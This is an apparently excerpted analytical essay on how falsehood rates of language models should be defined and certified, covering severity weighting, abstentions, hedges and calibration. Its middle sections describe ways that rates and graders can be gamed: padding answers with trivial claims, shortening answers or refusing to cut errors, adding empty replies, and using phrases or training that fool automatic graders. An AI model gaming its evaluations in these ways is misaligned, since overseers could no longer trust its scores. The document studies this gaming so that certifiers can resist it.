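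A threshold avoids numerical weights and produces a figure that ordinary readers can understand, such as "major errors in fewer than 1% of responses". But that figure depends on where the threshold is set and how reliably graders apply it, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's "major incorrect claim" figures as well as Wang's. A threshold also leaves out every error below it, though a thousand wrong middle initials would make a reference book bad even if none of them could hurt anyone.

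Harm also depends on the reader. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that a subtle, hedged falsehood that the reader notices and discounts differs from a confident one that the reader acts on, though both may get the same label. Their questionnaire can't supply weights for this difference, because it records how reliable people thought a model was without checking its answers. An auditor can't observe every reader, but the law handles the same difficulty by considering how a reasonable reader would understand the claim. When an advertiser targets a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the Federal Trade Commission considers a reasonable member of that group. For a chatbot, the user's message often identifies the group. For example, naming the wrong antidote is a material error if the user says that a child has swallowed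 something, but not if the user is plotting a novel.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem for weighted averages. If one claim in a million is a critical error with a weight of 25, it adds 0.000025 to the average severity per claim, the same as 25 minor errors and too little for any buyer to notice. A separate limit on critical errors would at least keep the average from hiding them, but the certifier would still have to find them. Wang tried to predict each model's major errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The predictions came within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and were too low for the other 17. A low rate of mild errors on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid severe ones on hard questions. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the average and also searching directly for the worst falsehoods a system can be made to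 produce. A certifier should report the result of that search separately from any rate, because it describes how bad the errors can get.

For a certificate, a separate rate and limit for each severity level is the best of these options on present evidence, because it doesn't require deciding how many wrong initials equal one wrong dose. A weighted average is more useful to a developer who needs a single number to compare versions of a model.

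Two kinds of experiment could change that judgement. Researchers could plant errors of each level in otherwise accurate answers, give them to people with a real decision to make, and record how often the decision changes. If major errors changed decisions far more often than minor ones, there would be evidence for the distinction between them, and a threshold would be easier to defend. Researchers could also have independent graders label the same errors by distance, harm and materiality, to see which of the three they can apply consistently. A simpler check, which an auditor can run on any existing set of labels, is to recalculate the result with every set of weights that doctors, patients and regulators consider reasonable. If the model passes with all of them, these groups don't need to agree on a single set.

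## How each rate can be lowered without better accuracy

A developer can lower a model's falsehood rate by making the model more accurate, or by changing the form of its answers so that the same knowledge scores better. Changing the form is usually easier. The rival rates differ in how easily they can be lowered this way, which is the first point their defenders disagree on.

### Padding answers with obvious truths

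The Marie Curie response could easily be padded in the way that Evans and colleagues warned about in 2021. One of its five claims is false, so its claim-level rate is 20%. If the model added 15 trivial facts, such as that Curie was a person, Warsaw is a city, and physics is a science, the response would make 20 claims and the rate would fall to 5%. The response-level verdict would not change, because the response would still give the wrong year of death.

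Adding $k/r-n$ true claims to an answer with $k$ false claims among $n$ lowers its rate to $r$. The Curie response would need 95 more true claims to reach 1%, which any reader would notice. But a developer whose model starts at 2% can reach 1% just by doubling the number of claims, if the added ones are true.

Pooling all claims makes padding easier still, because the padding doesn't have to be in the answers that contain errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers of five claims each, and 20 of the answers contain one false claim. The rate is 4% whether the auditor pools the claims or averages each answer's share of false claims. If the model then adds 1,500 trivial true claims to a single answer, the pooled rate falls to 1%, but the average share falls no lower than 3.8%. To lower the average by much, the developer has to pad most of the answers.

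In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much padding can raise a model's FActScore, the average share of claims that Wikipedia supports. They wrote a few sample biographies in two styles. One states only the obvious, and the other repeats an easy fact in different words (a footballer "is a professional football player" and "is part of a football squad"). They had the open-weight model Mistral-7B produce more text in each style, then trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to write that way. GPT-2's biographies that stated only the obvious scored 82.2%, while Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%.

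### Counting only informative claims

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, is a filter between the step that splits an answer into claims and the step that checks them. It first needs a list of statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". Each claim $c$ then gets a weight for how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those statements:

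$$w(c)=\min_{h}\big(-\log P(c\mid h)\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the list and a language model trained for the purpose estimates the probability $P$. "Curie was a person" has a probability near 1 and so a weight near 0. "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" has a low probability and a high weight. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, under two constraints. The claims must follow from the sentences they came from, and no claim in the set may imply another, which removes repetitions.

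| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher with Core.

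The filter also changes the scores of honest answers, because they contain easy truths too. On medical questions, the score for ordinary Mistral answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. A certifier who uses a fixed limit has to account for a shift of that size.

Subtracting a Core score from 100% also doesn't give a falsehood rate. GPT-2's trivial biographies would then be 99.3% false, although Wikipedia supports most of their claims. They score near zero presumably because hardly any of those claims survive the filter. An auditor who wants a falsehood rate should use Core to choose which claims count, and treat an answer with no claims left as having nothing to count.

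Jiang and colleagues concede that Core won't stop every kind of manipulation. I expect the next trick to be padding answers with specific facts that are easy to get right, such as the population of Warsaw. Core would rate such a fact as surprising and keep it, unless the auditor also removes off-topic claims, which the method allows.

### Longer answers and the share of errors

Padding lowers the rate only if the added claims are ones the model rarely gets wrong. When a longer answer contains more substantive detail, the share of false claims tends to rise. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to describe 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. For each subject, the prompts differed only in the length requested. Their grader checked each claim against a Wikipedia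 page and, if the page didn't support it, against a Google search. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 claims.

For the biographies, the error rate (the share of claims that were unsupported) rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies:

- Early errors might cause later ones. An unsupported claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect vanished after that. When the researchers put an error into the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue, 91.2% of the later claims were supported, against 90.8% after the original sentence.
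- The growing text might itself make accuracy harder. But a 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether a short or a long section on another topic came before it.
- The model might run out of facts it knows well. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when GPT-4o wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on each.

They conclude that the third explanation is the main one. The evidence fits this conclusion, although it comes from one model and they could not observe which facts GPT-4o had learned. The first test is less decisive than it looks because their example of a planted error is a wrong date of birth, which later sentences seldom depend on. A false premise in a legal answer could cause more errors later in the answer.

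For a certifier, the finding means that brevity lowers both the claim-level rate and the response-level rate, but the response-level rate falls much further. If the 100-word biographies made 15 claims each and the 500-word ones made 75, and errors were independent, 57% of the short biographies would contain at least one error, compared with nearly all of the long ones.

### Short answers and empty replies

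Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small open-weight models to give answers without errors. A long answer earned a reward of 1 if a grader found every claim supported, and 0 otherwise. In their tests, a response with no claims counted as fully correct.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B before and after training, in the version where the grader looked only at the final answer. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share the grader accepted. FACTS Grounding tests answers about a supplied document.

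| Test | | Responses with an error | False claims | Claims per response | True claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Before | 95.0% | 71.3% | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| | After | 56.0% | 47.8% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| LongFact | Before | 62.0% | 10.1% | 22.6 | 20.3 |
| | After | 25.3% | 3.8% | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| FACTS Grounding | Before | 52.9% | 16.4% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| | After | 17.6% | 7.4% | 4.5 | 4.2 |

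Both rates fell on every test, but the answers also lost 41% to 47% of their true claims. Part of the improvement comes from the answers being shorter. On LongFact, 38% of the original responses were free of errors. If the two halves of a response were equally reliable and their errors independent, 62% of half-length responses would be free of errors, since 0.62 squared is 0.38. The trained model, whose responses were half as long, reached 74.7%. If errors tend to occur together in the same responses, length explains less of the improvement.

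The rest of the improvement probably reflects better choices about what to leave out. False claims on LongFact fell by more than 80%, far more than true claims did. There is less evidence that the model learned new facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. Refusals especially inflate the FActScore result. Wang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of those questions. If every refusal counted as correct, about 80% of the biographies the model wrote contained an error.

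Training of this kind doesn't always reduce the number of true claims. In a second version, the grader also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The model trained this way made 6.1 true claims per FActScore response, up from 4.8, and 1.9 false ones, down from 11.8. On the other two tests, it still made fewer true claims than before.

The researchers had tried to prevent short answers by deducting up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little detail. This deduction was too small because a bare answer that is certain to be correct still gets 0.8, so a detailed answer has a higher expected reward only if it has more than an 80% chance of containing no errors. For 20 claims with independent errors, that requires a claim-level rate of about 1.1% or less, but Qwen started at 10.1% on LongFact. They also tried rewarding the model when another model preferred its answer to the original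 one, which barely increased the number of claims. Rewarding it directly for making more claims lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

A response-level rate can also fall because the model adds replies that make no claims. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain an error. If the model asks a clarifying question before each answer, it gives 200 responses, and the rate drops from 10% to 5% unless the auditor excludes the questions. The pooled claim-level rate and the session-level rate don't change.

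A developer can also lower the session-level rate, the share of sessions with an error, by making sessions shorter. They can stop the model from offering follow-up help, or start a new session after every few messages. The second method lowers the rate without changing what the user reads.

### Remedies for short answers

F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with LongFact in 2024, combines accuracy with a target number of claims, $K$. If an answer makes $N$ claims and the source supports $S$ of them, then

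$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{N},\qquad \text{recall}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The score is 0 if the source supports none of the answer's claims. An answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision, but at $K=64$ its recall is 1/64 and its score is about 3%.

Up to the target, the formula simplifies to $2S/(N+K)$. A model can still raise its score by padding. At $K=64$, the Curie response scores 11.6%, and the version with 15 trivial additions scores 45.2%. A model can also raise its expected score by guessing, as long as each added claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. At a score of 45.2%, that threshold is about 23%.

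Huang and Chen print a variant in which recall counts every claim, including false ones. At $K=64$, an answer with 64 claims, half of them false, scores 67% under their formula instead of 50%. They used the metric for training, with $K$ at 100, and treated a response as a good example only if it scored above 75%, so even a flawless answer needed more than 60 claims. They also rewarded individual sentences only when every claim in them was supported, which discourages guessing, and they report that their models gave more information without losing precision. But 60 claims is far too many for most questions, and a certifier would need a different $K$ for each kind of question. F1@K also isn't a falsehood rate, because at $K=64$ a flawless answer with 21 claims and an answer with 32 false claims out of 64 both score about 50%.

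Fixing the number of claims is simpler. The auditor asks every model for ten claims about a subject, for example, or scores only ten claims from each answer. Length then no longer affects the comparison, but the choice of claims does. A developer can put the safest claims first if the auditor scores the first ten, and can still dilute the errors with padding if the auditor draws ten at random. Asking for exactly ten claims also tests a kind of answer that users rarely request.

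Publishing the number of correct claims per response beside the rate lets the model answer naturally. Shorter answers then produce a lower count. Padding raises the count, but it doesn't lower a response-level rate, and a filter such as Core can remove most of it from the count. However, the certifier then has two figures instead of one, and must decide how few correct claims are too few.

### Adjusting for length

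OpenAI adjusts for length on HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which a grader awards points for meeting criteria such as mentioning a warning sign. Longer answers have more chances to meet them. A response of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000),$$

where $\ell$ is the length in characters. For the main test, $c$ amounts to 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and lost by 56.5 to 58.3 after it, because its answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760.

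The effect can be much larger. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers on the hard version of HealthBench averaged about 4,100 characters. Its adjusted score was 25.25, which implies an original score of about 42. The adjustment moved the model from ahead of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to behind both.

Developers adjust their systems to suit the scoring formula, as they would for any published rate. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose developers added a length target to its instructions because HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, penalises long answers. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose. At OpenAI's rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the shorter length added about 4.7 points even if the content was no better. The developers also told the system to keep doses, warning signs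 and other essential content. The system's answers below 2,000 characters had scored worst, so the scoring didn't simply favour the shortest answer.

A falsehood rate lacks that safeguard because, unlike HealthBench, it gives no points for useful content. A length adjustment for a response-level falsehood rate would have to penalise short answers instead of long ones. It would also need a coefficient, and the length study suggests that no single coefficient would work. GPT-4o's claim-level error rate rose by about 1 point per 100 words in biographies but 0.3 points for other subjects. OpenAI mentions no length adjustment for the response-level hallucination rate in Astra's system card.

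An adjustment can also let style make up for a dangerous mistake. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by keeping the score at zero for any response with a safety-critical error, however short the response is. A certifier could do the same by applying the limit on severe errors before any adjustment.

### Phrases that mislead the grader

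A developer can also try to change the verdict on each claim, which the tactics above leave alone. Changing the verdicts would lower every rate at once. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic graders that judge whether a summary agrees with its source document. They built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries. They also tried a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the document.

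Submitted alone, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on four of the six graders (on a scale from 0 to 1). Appended to a summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example that the researchers picked for its effect, the score of a false-sounding claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

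Ramprasad and Wallace's fixed phrases hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, which they simply prompted to rate each summary. Most current pipelines use a prompted language model and check claims one at a time, which should separate an empty phrase from the claim it is meant to help, so such phrases are probably less effective against them. But a developer can train a model against a grader for weeks and find subtler tricks. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same model graded the answers during training and on FACTS Grounding, so some of that improvement may come from fitting the grader rather than from better accuracy. The gains on FActScore and LongFact are more convincing because a different model graded those answers. A certifier should likewise use a grader that the developer couldn't train against, and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

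### An experiment that could settle the question

Nobody has yet compared the rates under equal optimization pressure. Wang and colleagues come closest, since they also tried rewarding the share of supported claims instead of flawless answers. This made claim-level accuracy slightly higher but had little benefit at the response level. However, the comparison takes up a few lines of an appendix and doesn't show how much either model padded its answers.

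A fuller test would train copies of one model, each to lower a different rate: the false share of all claims pooled together, the average false share per response, the share of responses with an error, or that same share with a minimum number of informative true claims required. Researchers would then measure what each copy knows with short questions on the same subjects, and have people who don't know which copy wrote an answer judge how useful it is. The rate whose fall best matches the gains on those two measures is the hardest to game. If the copy trained to produce fewer responses with errors gave thin answers and the copy trained on pooled claims stayed informative, the case for counting claims would be much stronger. If the minimum kept answers informative and the copy trained on pooled claims filled its answers with trivia, certifiers would have good reason to prefer counting responses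 with an error and requiring the minimum.

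## Whether refusals and hedged statements count

A model can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer, or soften one by hedging, for example by writing that Marie Curie "probably" died in 1936 (she died in 1934). Either can be an honest admission of uncertainty or just a way to lower the falsehood rate. A certifier has to decide whether refusals count in the rate's denominator and whether hedged falsehoods count as falsehoods.

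### Three error rates from the same answers

The effect of abstentions is easiest to see on short factual questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 such questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if they are confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

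Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model answered 46.9% of the questions correctly, abstained on 26.6% and got 26.5% wrong. Its error rate is 26.5% over all questions, 36.1% over the questions it attempted (26.5 out of 73.4), and 49.9% over the questions it did not answer correctly (26.5 out of 53.1).

The 26.5% is the useful figure for estimating how often users receive a wrong answer, and the 36.1% for deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given. The 49.9% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, about half the time it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

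Developers and testers use "hallucination" for different rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. Anthropic says the most direct measure of factual hallucination is the share of all questions answered incorrectly. Sonnet 5 therefore has a hallucination rate of 49.9% by the first definition and 26.5% by the second.

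The choice can reverse a ranking. Anthropic also published figures for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that rarely abstains:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Abstained | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 49.9% | 78.6% |

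Mythos 5 gives fewer wrong answers and many more right ones, yet its hallucination rate is far higher by Artificial Analysis's definition. The denominator includes only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Mythos 5 has few of these, and it gives a wrong answer to most of them.

This denominator can also make a model's hallucination rate rise when the model learns more. Suppose Sonnet 5 learned the answers to enough of the questions it had abstained on to raise its correct answers by 10 percentage points, and still gave the same wrong answers. Its errors would fall from 36.1% to 31.8% of attempts, but its hallucination rate would rise from 49.9% to 61.5%, because each new correct answer removes a question from the denominator.

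A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 39%. Those figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, Haiku's answers were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5's, about 58% of the time compared with 56%.

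### Which model leads

Artificial Analysis's main measure on the test is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. The lowest attempt rate among those models was 42%. By September 2026, however, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, which means it abstained or gave a partial answer on almost every question it didn't get right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers.

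In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and released version 1.1. A different model again leads on each of the three measures. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

The published figures imply that Carbon is right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, while Fable 5.1 is right on 68% and wrong on about 22%. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts a point for each error, so Carbon scores higher. If each error subtracted less than about half a point, Fable would score higher. Argon gives wrong answers on an even smaller share of the questions it doesn't get right, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

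For open-ended answers, an auditor can use only the first two denominators, dividing the number of responses that contain an error by either all prompts or the prompts the model answered. The auditor can't identify the questions the model "did not answer correctly", because no fixed list of facts defines a complete biography.

For a certificate, dividing by the number of prompts answered is safer than dividing by all prompts. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain an error. If it refused 91 of every 100 prompts at random, fewer than 1% of all prompts would get a false answer, so the model would pass a 1% limit even though the error rate among its answers was still 10%. Refusals would lower that rate only if the model refused the questions it was more likely to get wrong, which a certifier would want to encourage.

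A model could still pass by answering only easy questions, so the certifier should publish the abstention rate as well, and compare models on prompts they all answered. It should report separately any refusals unrelated to knowledge, such as refusals to help make a weapon.

Graders also need a precise definition of an abstention. "I don't know when Curie died" makes no claim about her death, whereas "No record of her death exists" makes a false one. If graders treat both as abstentions, a model can deny well-documented facts without affecting its falsehood rate.

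### Why models guess

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep inventing facts. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none. Guessing is the better strategy on such a test, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations.

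OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA's short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini ranks first by correct answers, although it was wrong almost three times as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini. It does worse on every error rate above. For example, 76% of its attempts were wrong, compared with 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would be enough to reverse the ranking.

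Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. The instructions state a target $t$, award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so it pays to answer only above the target. At a target of 90%, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect half a point from answering, while one that is 80% sure can expect to lose a point. A target of 50% makes an error cost 1 point, which is the penalty in AA-Omniscience's net score. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

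Kalai and colleagues cite several school and university entrance exams that have penalized wrong answers. Their main addition is to state in the question how confident a model should be before it answers, a target they call $t$. Without a stated target, abstaining often and abstaining rarely may both be reasonable, depending on how much an error is assumed to matter. AA-Omniscience instructs models to prefer abstaining to giving a wrong answer, but doesn't specify how sure they need to be. Stating the target also lets an auditor ask the same questions at several values of $t$ and check whether the model abstains more as $t$ rises.

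The proposal suits a benchmark better than a certificate, because ordinary users don't state a confidence target. A parent asking about a dose probably wants a higher target than a person settling a bet. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. A certifier would have to choose a target for each type of use.

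A target also differs from a limit on the error rate because it applies to each answer separately, so very safe answers can't make up for riskier ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are 99.9% likely to be correct and half are 98.5% likely. On average 0.8% are wrong, so the model passes a 1% limit, but at a target of 99% it should have withheld the 98.5% half.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change, because developers may ignore a separate hallucination test if it conflicts with widely quoted scores. One prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, has moved in this direction. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate).

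These weights do penalise guessing, but they also bring the denominator's odd property into the index. Suppose a model with Mythos 5's results learns the right answers to a further 1% of the questions, all of which it previously declined. The gain in accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index, but the hallucination rate rises from 78.6% to 81.6%, which subtracts about 0.15. If the index uses the raw percentages, the model loses points for knowing more. The net score doesn't have this problem, since an extra correct answer always raises it.

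*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), an older test made up of questions that invite common misconceptions, takes the opposite approach to accuracy-only scoring. It counts "no comment" as truthful because the reply asserts nothing false. A model that answered only that way would score as perfectly truthful, so the test also scores whether answers are informative. Other evaluators similarly publish the number of correct claims to expose models that keep their answers short. TruthfulQA's rule is right for a count of falsehoods, but it would be wrong to call a refusal a correct answer, because the user still doesn't have the information.

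### Four rules for hedged claims

Hedges are harder to score because a hedged claim still gives the reader something to believe. Suppose a model makes 200 claims. It states 190 of them plainly, and one of those is false. It introduces the other ten with "probably", and three of those are false. An auditor could apply any of four rules:

- Ignore the hedge, and count all three hedged errors in full.
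- Exempt hedged claims, and remove all ten from the count.
- Discount the errors, for example by counting each hedged falsehood as half an error.
- Score the hedges for calibration, meaning how well the expressed confidence matches the share of claims that turn out to be true. If "probably" means a 70% chance of being true, three errors in ten are exactly what the model led the reader to expect, so only errors beyond three would count.

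| Rule | Errors counted | Claims counted | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hedge | 4 | 200 | 2.0% |
| Exempt hedged claims | 1 | 190 | 0.5% |
| Count hedged errors as half | 2.5 | 200 | 1.25% |
| Count only errors beyond the expected three | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

With a 1% limit, the model fails under two rules and passes under the other two. Those other two would also give different results if five of the hedged claims had been false. The rate would still be 0.5% under the exemption, but the calibration rule would count two extra errors, for a rate of 1.5%.

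Ignoring the hedge is simple, and an auditor may do it by accident if the program that splits answers into claims turns "She probably died in 1936" into "She died in 1936". One argument for ignoring it is that a reader may remember the date and forget the "probably". But this counts a hedged error the same as a confident one, so a developer has no reason to make the model express doubt. Ignoring a weaker hedge can also make a reasonable statement false. A doctor may want to hear that a rash "could be" a sign of a rare disease even if it probably isn't, and removing the "could be" turns that sensible warning into a false diagnosis.

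Evans and colleagues were more permissive in their 2021 proposal. They thought truthfulness standards should allow AI systems to make statements that might be false, as long as the statements are suitably unconfident. They also distinguished probabilistic claims from unconfident ones. A dry day doesn't falsify the probabilistic claim "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow". The unconfident claim "I think it will rain tomorrow" does commit the speaker to rain, but less firmly than "It will rain tomorrow". An auditor who ignored hedges could still count the unconfident claim as false if the day stayed dry, but would need another way to score the probabilistic one.

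If hedged errors were penalized less, developers might make their models caveat everything. If hedged claims were exempt, a model could get a falsehood rate of zero by putting "probably" in front of every sentence. If hedged errors counted as half, the same trick would halve the rate. Users would also lose, because they could no longer use "probably" to identify the claims that are really in doubt.

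Another problem with discounting hedged falsehoods is that the size of the discount is arbitrary. It should depend on how much the hedge protects readers, and "probably" may protect them less than "I am only guessing". Evans and colleagues suggest that a hedged falsehood is less severe, which supports some discount but not a particular number.

### Scoring hedges for calibration

Calibration handles blanket caveats better, provided the auditor penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Suppose the auditor counted only errors beyond the 30% expected of claims marked "probably". A model could then put "probably" before 90 near-certain claims and ten wild guesses. If the 90 were true and all ten guesses were false, the hedged claims would be 90% accurate, and the auditor would count no errors.

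The Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts, avoids this. If a model gives claim $i$ a probability $p_i$, and $z_i$ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the score for $n$ claims is

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-z_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. For the ten claims above, three of which are false, stating a probability of 70% for each gives a score of 0.21. Certainty would give 0.30, and either 90% or 50% would give 0.25. So a model that gives every claim the same probability does best when that probability matches its accuracy. Hedging every claim worsens an accurate model's score. If 98% of its claims are true, stating them all plainly, which counts as 100%, gives 0.02, while putting a 70% "probably" before each gives about 0.10.

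The score is also better when a model gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones. A model that gave the seven true claims 95% and the three false ones 5% would score 0.0025. Giving every claim 70% would match the overall accuracy but be much less useful, because a reader couldn't tell which three to check.

A Brier score isn't a falsehood rate, and no ordinary buyer would understand a certificate that promised a Brier score below 0.02. The score also requires a probability for each hedge, and people don't agree on the probabilities. US intelligence analysts have an official scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, uses the same word for 66% to 100%. If 95% of a model's "likely" claims were true, it would be underconfident on the first scale and well calibrated on the second. The certifier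 would have to publish a scale before the test, and ideally the model would explain it to users.

Calibration also doesn't apply to single statements. If a model says that a train will "probably" leave from platform 4 and it leaves from platform 6, the model may still have been right to say "probably". An auditor can find out only by checking many claims with the same hedge. That works for certifying a whole system, but someone ruling on a complaint about one statement would have to ask whether the evidence available to the model justified that much confidence.

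### Whether hedges match accuracy, and how readers take them

Any rule that gives credit for hedging assumes that models hedge where they are likely to be wrong. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested a related assumption, that the confidence in a model's wording matches the model's own uncertainty. The models largely failed, and simply prompting them to express uncertainty helped only a little. A falsehood audit has to compare the wording with the facts instead, because a model that has high confidence in a wrong date and states it plainly is expressing its confidence faithfully but still misinforming the reader.

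Training models to give numerical probabilities may help. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, taught a small open-weight model to break a long answer into claims and give each a probability of being correct. The system then drops claims whose probability is below a chosen threshold and prints the probability beside each of the others. An auditor wouldn't need a scale to interpret these numbers, as they would for words such as "probably".

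Their reward for factual accuracy works much like Kalai and colleagues' penalty, but it scores every claim in a long answer instead of one short answer. Each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true, the same trade-off as a confidence target of 60%.

On biographies, 65.9% of the trained model's claims were accurate, against 47.1% for a rival training method. On FactBench, another set of prompts for long answers, the trained model gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one only about two-thirds of the time, where chance would give half. That was still 16% better than an earlier calibration method. On biographies, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from about 12 percentage points in the original model to about 19 after training. A certifier who exempted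 claims that this model marked as doubtful would exempt many true claims and fail to exempt many false ones.

Liu and Wang also found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together made calibration difficult to train. As the model became more accurate, the easiest way to increase its reward was to give every claim high confidence, so they had to train the two separately. A developer who optimises for a certificate that combines a falsehood rate and a calibration score into one number could run into the same problem.

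In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct. So readers do notice hedges, which is a reason not to ignore them altogether. But the study measured what people believed about an answer, which may differ from what they would do after reading a hedged claim about a drug or a visa.

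Until there is better evidence, a certifier should count a hedged claim in full in the main falsehood rate if the wording presents it as more likely true than not. Developers then can't lower the rate by adding caveats. These hedged claims should also count in a separate calibration score. Claims that only raise a possibility or that state a probability should count only in that score. Counting hedged claims in full is harsh on a model that hedges honestly, but the model gets credit in the calibration score, where a buyer who values candour can see it.

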